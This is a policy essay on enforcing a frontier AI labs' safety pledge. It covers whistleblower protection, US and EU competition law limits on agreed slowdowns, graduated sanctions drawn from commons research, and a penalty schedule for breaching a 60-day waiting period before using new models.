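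A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger even if no law had been broken. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the yearly defence bill (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). The Senate then failed to bring its defence bill to the floor in a 50–46 vote. In September the watchdog POGO (2026) expected that negotiators might work from the committee's version instead, in which case the amendment would not get the vote its sponsors wanted.

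Even if the bill passes, it may not help some of the best-placed witnesses. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that the bill covers a lab's employees and contractors but not, on a plain reading, researchers whose own employer has an agreement to test the lab's models. METR's staff at Anthropic could therefore be left unprotected. The only legal violations the bill covers are federal ones, so it would not protect an employee who reported that a lab had broken California's SB 53 unless the employee could also show a danger.

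### What a pledge can add by contract

Labs can close many of these gaps themselves. Each signatory could promise not to punish anyone, including contractors, evaluators and suppliers' staff, for reporting a suspected breach to the panel in good faith, and not to enforce a confidentiality agreement against them. If a lab dismisses or demotes an informant within 90 days of the report, it should have to prove that it had another reason. Gitau and colleagues propose the same presumption for the federal bill. A dismissal in January shows why this would help. OpenAI removed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. It gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

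Shares matter more than salary to many lab employees. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Employees who keep their shares also have a financial reason to keep a breach secret, since exposure could lower the shares' value.

Suppose an engineer has $10 million in shares and sees a 30% chance of losing them by reporting a breach. The expected loss is $3 million. If the panel confirms 60% of such reports, a reward for confirmed reports would have to be at least $5 million to cover that loss. The trustee who holds the labs' deposits could protect the engineer more cheaply by guaranteeing the shares, because the guarantee costs nothing unless a lab retaliates. A smaller reward could then compensate for stress and career damage.

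The panel could pay employees fixed rewards for reporting breaches, for example $100,000 when it opens a case based on a report and $2 million if it confirms a serious breach. Fixed sums would work better than a percentage of the penalty. A percentage would pay nothing when the penalty is a forced delay, while 15% of a forfeited $4 billion deposit would be $600 million, enough to tempt an employee to let a small breach grow before reporting it.

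Two of the antitrust rules need changing. The 120-day period for internal reports is twice as long as a 60-day waiting period, so ten days would be more sensible. A lab also should not be able to cancel an employee's reward by confessing first, because it could then respond to an internal complaint by rushing to confess to the panel.

### Signs that reporting has failed

Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in 2004 that the violations companies disclosed under the Environmental Protection Agency's policy were usually minor, often matters of record-keeping. Labs could likewise report late paperwork to look honest while they hid early use of a model. A panel should look out for several patterns:

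| Pattern | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Labs report only trivial breaches | They expect serious ones to stay hidden | More audits, and no credit for minor reports in a serious case |
| Reports arrive just after auditors ask questions | Labs are waiting to see whether anyone notices | End the discount earlier |
| One lab keeps reporting the same kind of breach | It treats the reduced penalty as a price | Full penalty for repeats |
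| No employee reports anything for a year | Staff do not know about the channel or do not trust it | Anonymous staff survey by the evaluators |
| Near-miss reports drop after a penalty | Staff think the panel used their reports | Investigate any leak and publish the result |
| Informants leave within months | Retaliation that is hard to prove | Interview them, and extend the 90-day presumption |

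The panel can also compare the breaches labs report with its own findings. If auditors choose projects at random and find ten breaches, four of which the labs had already reported, labs are probably reporting about 40% of the breaches that auditors can find. With few signatories, the numbers will be small, so the panel may need several years of audits to get a reliable figure.

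## Keep the penalties within competition law

A penalty works best when the labs agree on it in advance, put it in writing and let someone check that everybody complies. A lawyer accusing the labs of collusion would look for the same things. A vague pledge with no penalties carries much less legal risk, but it deters nobody. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains that commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection might make an agreed pause in AI development work, but they also help to prove that competitors made an agreement and what its terms were.

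### How American courts judge agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A lab that slows down on its own does not break it, so anyone who sues must first prove an agreement.

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing and limits on output, as illegal per se, without considering the reasons for them. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can answer that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

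An agreement to hire auditors leaves every lab free to develop and sell what it likes, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason. But the 60-day waiting period and the 15% limit on capabilities research both slow the improvement of competing products. A court might treat that as a limit on output without considering whether the danger was real.

Customers can claim triple damages, and each defendant that loses is liable for the full amount, so if a slowdown cost subscribers $500 million, a single lab could owe $1.5 billion. State attorneys general can also sue, regardless of the federal government's view of the pledge. Felstead argues that the prospect of years in court deters labs even from agreements that courts would eventually uphold.

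### Why safety is a difficult defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended an ethical rule that stopped its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that such bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so a court could not accept that competition was too dangerous for one industry.

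A lab that defended a slowdown by saying that racing is unsafe would be making nearly the same argument. It would do better to argue that a particular duty helps competition. Common safety tests, for example, let customers compare models, and labs can then compete on the results. That is a good defence of a duty to test and publish, but not of a cap on research. Felstead sees some room to argue that AI is different because its catastrophic risks fall largely on people who are not party to any sale.

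Sports leagues get more freedom because they cannot exist without common rules. For that reason, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason in 1984 to limits on televised college football, though it still found the limits illegal. Labs can build models without agreements among themselves, so they would struggle to claim the same treatment.

### When exclusion becomes a group boycott

A group boycott is an agreement among competitors not to deal with another business. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers refused to supply any shop that sold copies of their designs. Their guild audited its members' books, fined those who supplied a blacklisted shop, and ran its own tribunals with a right of appeal. The Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal, even if the copying was also unlawful. An independent panel and a right of appeal therefore do not make a boycott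 lawful.

Courts are more tolerant when a group only expels a member. In 1985 the Supreme Court considered a buying cooperative that had expelled an office-supplies shop without a hearing. The Court said that expulsion is illegal per se only if the group has market power or controls something that firms need to compete. No lab needs the Frontier Model Forum to compete, so a court would probably judge expulsion from it under the rule of reason.

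A joint refusal to supply chips would be much riskier. In 1961 the Court let a maker of gas burners sue a trade association whose member utilities refused to supply gas for burners the association had not approved. A supplier that decides alone whom to serve is usually safe, as when each browser maker decides which certificate issuers to trust.

### How the risk grows with the commitment

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes a scheme in which a lab stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The other labs learn of the failure and stop work on similar models until the danger is under control. The legal risk depends heavily on the form of the pledge, so the table sets out the paper's four versions of the scheme with the risk that Felstead's analysis implies for each.

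| Version | What binds a lab | Who enforces it | Legal risk in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing | Nobody, though the public and whistleblowers can apply pressure | Low |
| Mutual auditor | Its own contract with an auditor that all the labs share | The auditor | Intermediate |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with the other labs | The other labs, through contractual penalties and an arbitrator | High |
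| Pausing requirement | The law | A regulator, with fines | Low |

The antitrust risk rises as the labs make firmer commitments to each other, but it falls when a legislature imposes the duty, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor especially promising. They also suggest that labs might avoid antitrust trouble by each signing with a third party, though they say they are not experts in antitrust law. Felstead is more cautious, because one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work. An appeals court took a similar view in 2000 of Toys "R" Us, which had persuaded toy makers, one by one, to restrict sales to discount warehouses. The court found a boycott among the toy makers because each had agreed only on condition that its rivals did too.

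A careful lab wants the same condition in a safety pledge, because it will wait 60 days only if its rivals also wait. The assurance that persuades the lab to sign is therefore also evidence against the lab. Separate contracts are safer if each makes sense on its own. For example, a lab could promise to test its models whatever the other labs do, and forfeit a deposit if it doesn't.

### What each penalty adds to the risk

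Courts are more willing to accept a restriction if it is reasonably necessary for a lawful joint project. A penalty for missing an audit is therefore easier to defend than the same penalty for developing AI too fast. The ratings below are judgements, since no court has ruled on a penalty scheme for AI labs.

| Penalty the labs agree on | For breaking a duty to test or hire an auditor | For breaking a limit on speed |
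|---|---|---|
| Publication | Low risk | Moderate |
| Fine or forfeited deposit | Low to moderate | High |
| Delay or cut in research computing | High | High |
| Loss of membership | Low, unless labs need membership to compete | Moderate |
| Joint refusal to supply | High | High |
| Permission for the others to relax the same duty | Low | Moderate |

**Publication** is safest when the public gets the same information as the other labs. Rivals can coordinate by privately exchanging detailed figures, and in 1936 the Supreme Court upheld an order against many of the Sugar Institute's practices. Any safety grades shown privately to labs' chief executives should therefore leave out unreleased products and research plans.

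A fine looks more like cartel enforcement if the money goes to competitors, because the lysine cartel made members who sold more than their quota compensate the others. Paying the money into a research fund avoids that resemblance. But a fine for each day a lab gains by breaking a commitment still charges the lab for moving faster, which a plaintiff could describe as a tax on output.

**An agreed delay** keeps a better product from customers, even if the lab's only offence was to miss an audit. Delays are the best penalty for breaches that could decide which lab wins the race, but they are among the hardest for labs to agree on lawfully.

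Excluding a lab is defensible if it loses only its vote or the right to use a logo. Supply contracts that restrict an offender are riskier. Even if each lab signs its own contract, a court could treat the contracts as one boycott if the labs had agreed to demand the same clause.

**Retaliation** creates the least legal difficulty when each lab acts alone. A lab that independently matches a rival's weaker safeguards is competing, so Section 1 does not stop it, even if the result is dangerous. Section 1 could apply to a joint plan to punish outsiders, and Alaga and Schuett advise labs not to retaliate against developers that stay out.

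### European competition law

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million under this rule. The two companies had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel.

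An agreement is lawful if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. European judges have also sometimes accepted aims other than competition as a justification. In 2006 the EU's highest court rejected two swimmers' challenge to a doping ban but said such penalties must be proportionate. In 2023 it ruled that agreements whose object is to restrict competition, which might include a waiting period, cannot be justified this way.

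The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. A prohibited agreement is also void, and European courts can refuse to enforce an arbitrator's award based on it. A lab that forfeited a deposit under such an agreement might be able to get it back.

### The lawsuit over the alleged slowdown

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and an injunction. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on executives' public statements and press reports rather than internal documents. The complaint treats Amodei's September essay as an offer and a rival's reply as acceptance.

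Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that the decision to go ahead shows they intended to.

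The writer Amee Vanderpool notes that the complaint also cites a July statement by senior lab staff, who acknowledged competitive pressure against slowing down alone and asked the government to support a global effort. American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, and the plaintiffs say they do not object to such requests.

As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on any part of the case. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement and that subscribers lost something as a result. Executives who separately praise the same idea have not necessarily made an agreement. If the labs signed a contract with penalties for moving too fast, future plaintiffs could prove an agreement much more easily.

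### The request for a waiver

The companies' request has had a poor reception in Washington. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption for a coordinated slowdown, one much broader than the waiver in Amodei's essay. "Moat-digging" means protecting a company's position by keeping competitors out. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. No bill to create one appears to be pending.

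A waiver from an agency would offer only partial protection. The Justice Department can promise not to sue, but it cannot stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing. The White House's part in the Accord does not make the labs immune either. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from oil companies, holding that officials could not make a price-raising scheme lawful by tacitly approving it.

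The president already has one power that comes close to what Amodei wanted. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors to meet a threat to national defence, which gives participants a legal defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. The government used this power for medical supplies during the pandemic in 2020, but it would use it for a slowdown only if the administration wanted one.

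Official guidance is more likely. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who later became FTC chair, voted against the withdrawal. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) took his vote as a sign that the FTC might want new guidelines. By June the two agencies had opened a public inquiry on the subject, and several respondents asked them to protect joint safety work by AI labs.

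In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to a panel of competition experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption, but many thought guidance would help. One preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can amend a law, and did not want courts or agencies to weigh safety against competition. Another warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The panel's opposition to an exemption is more striking because the Chamber, a business lobby, chose its members.

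### Whether legal fear or collusion is the greater danger

Supporters of clearer protection argue that labs may give up lawful and useful work because they fear lawsuits. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones they had already released. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) suggests that they may have feared more scrutiny under competition law for sharing unreleased models. If so, the law kept outside testers away from the models whose dangers were least known. The paper argues that policy can make room for such work without abandoning the core principles of competition law.

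The evidence for this fear is thin. The labs may have wanted to protect trade secrets, and three of them started talks in 2026 without waiting for a waiver. But agreements that lawyers stopped at the draft stage leave little public trace, so the problem could be larger than it looks.

On the other side, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and explain how to organise safety talks in the meantime. Some conservatives also oppose an exemption. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) opens with a demand to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel".

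A slowdown would also benefit the companies that want one, by saving them money on computing power and helping the leader stay ahead. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning when Amodei proposed slowing down. Alaga and Schuett warn that a leader could even trigger pauses dishonestly to hold back its rivals. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using their joint work on pollution controls to delay those controls, and the carmakers settled.

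Penalties make this objection stronger. Cartels last longer when they can monitor their members and penalize those who cheat. If the labs built a system to enforce a waiting period, they could use the same meetings and accounts to keep prices up. Any exemption should therefore name the duties it covers, expire on a fixed date, and require published terms and an enforcer with no stake in the labs. Felstead also opposes a general exemption, so the disagreement is over how much protection the labs need short of one. Guidance is probably enough for testing and audits, but it is not enough for an agreed delay, because a private plaintiff could still ask a court to treat the delay as a limit on output.

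### Lawful routes and the penalties they can carry

| Route | Source of protection | Penalties it could carry | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contracts with a common auditor | Each lab makes its own promise | Publication; a deposit forfeited for the lab's own missed tests | Promises that depend on rivals' promises look like one agreement |
| Standards body | Rule of reason, and single rather than triple damages if it notifies the government | Publication; loss of certification | The companies that take part do not get this protection |
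| Agency review letter | The Justice Department says it does not intend to sue | Publication, modest fines and loss of membership | States and private plaintiffs can still sue |
| Supervised self-regulatory body | A statute, together with real government supervision | All forms, including delay and exclusion | Needs legislation and a capable supervisor |
| Statute that imposes the duty | Obeying the law is not a conspiracy | Fines, delays and bans from the market, which a regulator imposes | Slow and politically difficult |

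A standards body can write the tests and certify the labs that pass them, but it must keep any one group of companies from controlling the result. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled against a maker of steel electrical conduit that had tried to keep plastic conduit out of a safety code. The company and its allies had packed a standards meeting with 230 recruits and won the vote by 394 to 390. A body that writes standards for labs should therefore give votes to customers, insurers and independent researchers as well.

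Another law protects joint research ventures by guaranteeing that they are judged under the rule of reason and by limiting damages, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes amending it to allow restrictions demonstrably linked to a safety risk, under a transparent and time-limited process. The amendment could cover a pause after a failed test, but a permanent cap on research would not fit easily.

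Review letters suit a pledge ready to sign, because the Justice Department assesses the specific conduct the companies describe. A request would have to describe the penalties as well as the duties. Replies can take months, but during the pandemic the Department and the Federal Trade Commission promised answers within seven days of receiving the necessary information. A letter that approved deposits for missed audits would be useful even if the Department refused to approve delays.

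A supervised body could go further, as FINRA does under the SEC. A state could also create one, but state officials would need to review each important penalty on its merits and have the power to overturn it. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled on a North Carolina dental board that had driven cheaper teeth-whitening services out of the market. It refused the board antitrust immunity because most of the members were practising dentists and the state had not actively supervised them.

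If Congress enacted the waiting period that Amodei proposed, a regulator could order the delays that labs cannot safely agree on themselves. Labs could still add deposits by contract, and the deposits would be easier to defend because the law would already forbid early use. Labs could not add a boycott, because the court ruled against the dress designers' guild even assuming that copying was illegal.

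## Combine the penalties into a graded schedule

No single penalty suits every breach, because a lab gains almost nothing by filing a report late but may win the race by secretly using a new model for 60 days. A pledge therefore needs a schedule that sets the starting penalty for each kind of breach and the conditions under which that penalty rises.

### Why many schemes start small

In *Governing the commons*, Ostrom (1990) studied villages that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for centuries without ruining them. The villagers themselves punished rule-breakers with graduated sanctions, which rise with the seriousness of the offence and the offender's record. The first penalty was usually a surprisingly small fine, and the last could be banishment.

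Ostrom argues that most people will keep a costly rule if they believe their neighbours keep it too. A small fine reminds the offender of the rule and shows that neighbours who cheat are unlikely to get away with it either. Somebody fined heavily for breaking the rule in an emergency may resent it so much that they stop cooperating.

Later research gives this idea moderate support. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) found graduated sanctions in 13 of 17 successful cases and 7 of 19 failures. Monitoring was more closely linked to success. Monitors who were users or answered to them were present in 27 of 29 successful cases but only one of nine failures. Three communities in Maharashtra, India, all had graduated penalties on paper for misusing their forests, but only the successful one applied them strictly.

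De Moor, Farjam and colleagues are more sceptical in *Taking sanctioning seriously* (2021). They studied the written rules of 24 long-lived commons and found that graduated sanctions were rare in the Netherlands and almost absent in Spain and England. Fewer than half of the Dutch and Spanish rules carried any penalty, compared with 79% in England, where users had less say in the rules. Labs that help write a pledge may likewise need less punishment to keep it.

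The Dutch commoners used graduated sanctions mainly for immediate threats, and the sanctions could escalate quickly. In 1617 the town of Coevorden imposed a fine of one daalder on anyone who put an unbranded animal on the common. If the owner had not branded the animal within eight days, the town charged another daalder and then confiscated the animal.

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) applies a similar idea to companies. Its enforcement pyramid has persuasion at the wide base, where regulators handle most cases. The steps above that are a warning letter, a fine, prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and, at the top, permanent loss of the licence. The regulator moves up a step when a company refuses to comply and becomes lenient again when the company cooperates.

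Intermediate penalties make a regulator's threats credible. A regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air will rarely use it, so stations can ignore its smaller demands. The schedule also needs a penalty harsher than fines, because some breaches are worth more to a company than any fine the regulator can impose. Escalation also discourages stalling, since a company that drags out negotiations faces heavier penalties.

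*Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), a review of research on this approach, covers 24 examples that researchers had evaluated directly. The approach did better than the alternatives in eight, worse in six, and had mixed results or showed no difference in the other ten. Researchers expect it to work better when the regulator and the company deal with each other repeatedly and the company knows that the regulator will carry out its threats.

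### When the first breach may be the last

A small first penalty is useful only if the regulator will deal with the lab again. A lab that secretly uses a new model to build a decisive successor may never need to commit a second breach. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion fails when a profit-seeking company meets the regulator only once. They add that fines do not deter a company that ignores its own interests, so the regulator also needs the power to stop such a company from operating.

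Ostrom also describes an exception. During a severe drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, even the guards were tempted to break the dikes and take water, so all the men patrolled the dikes together every night until the emergency ended. The village relied on closer monitoring because a fine could not have brought the water back.

Labs could do the same by letting evaluators check the logs every day of a waiting period. If the logs show early use, the panel should be able to order the lab to stop within 48 hours, before it decides on a penalty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) mentions a stronger safeguard that others have proposed for countries, in which each holds a key to the others' AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding it. The labs have nothing like this, so the penalty for concealed early use should start near the top of the schedule, even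 for a lab with a clean record.

### A schedule for the 60-day waiting period

The illustrative schedule below assumes that Congress has written the waiting period into law or that a government agency supervises the panel, since labs cannot safely agree on delays among themselves. It also assumes that each lab has left a deposit with a trustee, set at $4 billion for a lab with $50 billion in yearly revenue. On each day of delay, the lab may not do AI research with any model more capable than its current best.

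| Breach | Penalty for a first breach | Penalty for a repeat within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Late report, with no sign of early use | $50,000 a day | $100,000 a day, then $200,000 |
| Early use that the lab reports within seven days of discovering it | 1.1 days of delay for each day of early use | 3 days for each day |
| Early use that somebody else finds first, without concealment | 3 days for each day | 4.5 days for each day |
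| Concealed early use | 3 days for each day, one-sixtieth of the deposit for each day, and no new chips for 90 days | 4.5 days for each day, the whole deposit, and expulsion |
| Shutting out evaluators or ignoring the panel | The whole deposit, expulsion, and no new chips until the lab complies | The same |

As with Formula 1's bands for overspending, a lab can use the schedule to predict roughly what penalty a breach will bring. The penalties for early use grow each day, so a lab that has started early still has a reason to stop. A lab that forfeits money must refill its deposit before it uses another new model. The forfeited money goes to an outside research fund. In a computer model by Zosh et al., draconian penalties emerged when policy makers could redistribute the fines, which is a further reason to keep the money away from the people who set the penalties.

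### Three cases

The calculations use the earlier deterrence condition. They assume that a delay has an 80% chance of still hurting the lab when it takes effect and that the loss of the deposit is certain.

| | Report filed ten days late | Model used 20 days early, self-reported | Concealed use 60 days early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Missed deadline; the logs show no early use | Early use from day 40, reported within a week with complete logs | Early use from the first day, with altered logs; an employee reported it |
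| Standard penalty | $1 million | 60 days of delay | 180 days of delay |
| Discount or increase | Halved for a first late report, to $500,000 | Cut to 22 days for self-reporting | Loss of the $4 billion deposit and 90 days without new chips |
| Appeal | In writing; the trustee holds the money until it ends | Only on the number of days, since the lab admits the breach; the delay runs meanwhile | Full appeal within 20 days; the delay runs meanwhile, and the trustee holds the deposit |
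| Does the penalty deter at 30% detection? | Yes | Only if a 60-day lead is worth less than about $4.3 billion | Only if a 60-day lead is worth less than about $4.3 billion |
| At 70% detection? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

**The late report.** Suppose the lab saved $100,000 in staff time by filing late. The expected fine is $150,000 at a 30% chance of detection and $350,000 at 70%. Both exceed the savings, so the fine deters at either rate. In practice, anyone can see a missed deadline. The greater danger is that the lab is late because it is hiding something, so evaluators should check its logs before the panel treats the delay as a paperwork problem.

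A lab that reports its own breach loses 22 days for certain after gaining 20, so it cannot profit by planning a breach and then confessing. If it conceals the breach and the detection rate is 30%, it loses an average of 14.4 days (0.3 × 0.8 × 60) and $400 million of its deposit. If a 60-day lead is worth $2 billion, $400 million equals 12 days, so the total loss is equivalent to 26.4 days and the lab does better to confess. If the lead is worth more than about $3.2 billion, the lab does better to conceal the breach. At 70% detection, the expected delay alone is 33.6 days, so confessing is better whatever the lead is worth.

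A lab that conceals its breach and has a 30% chance of being caught expects to lose 43 days and $1.2 billion. If the 60-day lead it gained is worth $2 billion, the combined loss equals 79 days, which is more than it gained. But in the earlier illustration, a two-month lead could be worth as much as $34 billion. The $1.2 billion would then equal only two days, and the lab would come out about 15 days ahead. At this detection rate, a delay would have to last 250 days to deter the lab by itself. At 70% detection, the expected delay is 101 days, which is enough unless the lab's lead has grown beyond 101 days by the time the delay begins.

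The 180-day delay is enough to deter violations if the chance of detection is at least 42%. Below that, the schedule also depends on a deposit, and the size of that deposit is a guess.

### What each penalty needs

The schedule relies on several enforcers, including a panel, a trustee and chip suppliers. *Smart regulation* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2017) favours mixtures of this kind, in which businesses and non-governmental organisations do some of the regulator's work. The table compares the forms of penalty and shows how much of what each requires was in place in early December 2026.

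| Penalty | What it needs | Exists | Missing | Speed | Who else it hurts | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay or cut in research computing | Audited logs, a panel, legal authority | Evaluators in some labs | Shared logs, panel, authority | Weeks | Customers, if a release is late | Endless litigation, as with Manchester City |
| Repayment | Regular figures and a timetable that the panel sets | A one-off snapshot from Anthropic | Both | Months | Almost nobody | Postponement, as with Kazakhstan's oil |
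| Retaliation | Prompt news of breaches, and limits on what labs may relax | Some labs' own clauses | Reliable news, common limits | Days to months | The public | False alarms, which set off price wars in cartels |
| Fine set by law | A statute that covers the duty | Laws in California and the EU | Any law requiring the wait | Months to years | Almost nobody | Low maximums; firms that treat the fine as a price, as some carmakers did |
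| Deposit | A contract, a trustee, an arbitrator | Arbitration law | The contract and the trustee | Days after a ruling | Investors | A lead worth more than the deposit |
| Exclusion | Suppliers that act on rulings, with protection from boycott claims | Suppliers with enough power | Contract terms, legal protection | Hours for cloud services, months for chips | The lab's customers | An empty threat, as in the chemical industry's Responsible Care |
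| Publication | A credible publisher and an audience that can act | METR's right to publish on Anthropic | A right to publish breaches at every lab | Days | Honest labs, if the public blames them all | Indifference, as when the Pentagon hired xAI |

A shared system of logs is the most useful missing piece, because a panel cannot fairly order a delay, a repayment or a forfeit for early use without one. The Accord's signatories have until 31 December to hire external auditors, who could start building it. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering whether to turn the Accord into binding regulation, which could provide the authority to order delays.

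Labs could start in January with the least risky parts, which are published findings and modest deposits for missed audits. They could add the penalties for early use once the logs and the law are ready.

### Clauses for five likely failures

**A signatory withdraws to avoid a penalty.** If a lab could leave on 30 days' notice and a ruling with appeal took 50 days, the lab could start using its model early, give notice the same day and leave before the case ended. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends that agreements between countries run for a fixed term and allow withdrawal only in extraordinary circumstances. Labs could adopt a two-year term and let the panel decide what counts as extraordinary.

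A lab that did not want to renew would give 12 months' notice and keep all its duties until its membership ended. Leaving would not close an open case or cancel a penalty. The trustee would keep the deposit for another year, and suppliers would maintain their restrictions until the lab had served its delay. A court may refuse to order a former member to stop its research, so the contract should turn each unserved day of delay into a debt that the parent company guarantees. Strict exit terms will discourage some labs from signing, but a lab that insists on being free to leave at any time gives its rivals little assurance.

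**An outsider could overtake the signatories**, though Gan gives some reason to think this would take longer than the size of their lead suggests. In his model of two countries, the follower advances partly by learning from the leader. If the leader pauses, the follower has less to learn as the gap closes, so it catches up more slowly. But *How to Catch a GPU* says the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities may fall over time, which may increase the number of possible challengers.

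The clause should apply only when independent evaluators find that an outsider's model matches the signatories' best, because every delayed lab will claim that somebody is about to overtake it. The panel could then replace the rest of a delay with a forfeit, or shorten the waiting period equally for all signatories. Protection of model weights and safeguards against biological and chemical weapons would stay in force. This clause weakens the schedule when the race is closest, but without it the signatories would probably abandon the pledge.

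**The auditor makes a mistake.** Suppose an audit team wrongly reports early use in 5% of the waiting periods that labs comply with. If a second team independently made the same mistake at the same rate, both would be wrong in only 0.25% of cases. But if each team catches 70% of real breaches, requiring both to find a breach independently would cut detection to 49%. The second team should therefore check the log entries that the first team relied on, rather than repeat the whole search.

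Under the clause, no delay could be imposed on a lab until a second team had made this check, which should take no more than ten days. If the lab later won its appeal, a common fund would pay it for the days it had lost. Auditors can also err by ignoring breaches. In 1704 the Dutch commoners of Raalterwoold set a fine of two gold guilders for grazing sheep in a forbidden area, and made sworn officials who failed to report an offence pay four times as much. An auditor who knowingly leaves out a breach should likewise lose more than the audit fee.

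If the offender is the market leader, the panel may hesitate to punish it because the other members need it. *Responsive regulation (4)* notes that enforcers tend to pursue easy cases and avoid hard ones. The pledge should therefore require the panel to open a case within seven days whenever the logs show early use, and to publish its reasons if it drops the case. Anyone with a financial interest in the accused lab or a rival should be recused. The deposit should be a fixed share of revenue, here 8%, so that larger labs deposit more. A lab with $100 billion in revenue would deposit $8 billion.

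The leader may still be ahead after serving its delay. This is acceptable as long as the breach left it no better off than complying would have.

**A government agency may need the offender's model for defence or an emergency.** The ban applies only to AI research, so the agency could use the model for its own work once a named senior official had asked for it in writing. The other signatories would learn of the request, even if the details stayed secret. If the lab used the model to do AI research for the government, those days would not count towards its delay. A contract cannot override a government's legal power to compel the lab, but the lab could still forfeit money for the days of delay it did not serve.

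### How to tell whether the schedule works

If the panel records no breaches for two years, the labs may have kept the pledge or the auditors may have missed every breach. Suppose the signatories have 24 waiting periods between them, each with a one-in-ten chance of being broken. If auditors catch 70% of breaches, the chance that the panel records none is 0.93²⁴, or 18%. If they catch 30%, it is 0.97²⁴, or 48%. Ostrom points out that a villager who patrols and finds nobody cheating learns that others are keeping the rules. But the villager would probably have noticed a neighbour taking water. A panel can be as reassured by a clean record only if it knows what share of breaches its auditors would catch.

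To estimate the detection rate, evaluators could, with the labs' consent, add realistic false records of breaches to the logs without telling the auditors. If the auditors found 14 out of 20, the estimated rate for such breaches would be 70%, although with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. Even 46% is above the 42% detection rate at which the 180-day delay deters by itself. The test doesn't cover early use that never enters the logs, for which the panel must still rely on employees and cloud providers.

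The panel should also publish the time from each breach to the ruling, and the share of penalties that labs serve in full. If the panel has fined labs for ten late reports but never opened a case about early use, it may be choosing easy cases. A lack of severe penalties is harder to interpret. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a study of 96 Australian regulators, in which one group of regulators had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. Companies may have complied because they feared those powers, or the regulators may have been timid. The study could not measure how well the regulators achieved their goals.

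Finally, the panel needs to know whether the waiting period improves safety, since a lab can wait the full 60 days without doing anything useful. Evaluators should count the serious problems they find in each new model during the wait, and how many the lab fixes before putting the model to use.
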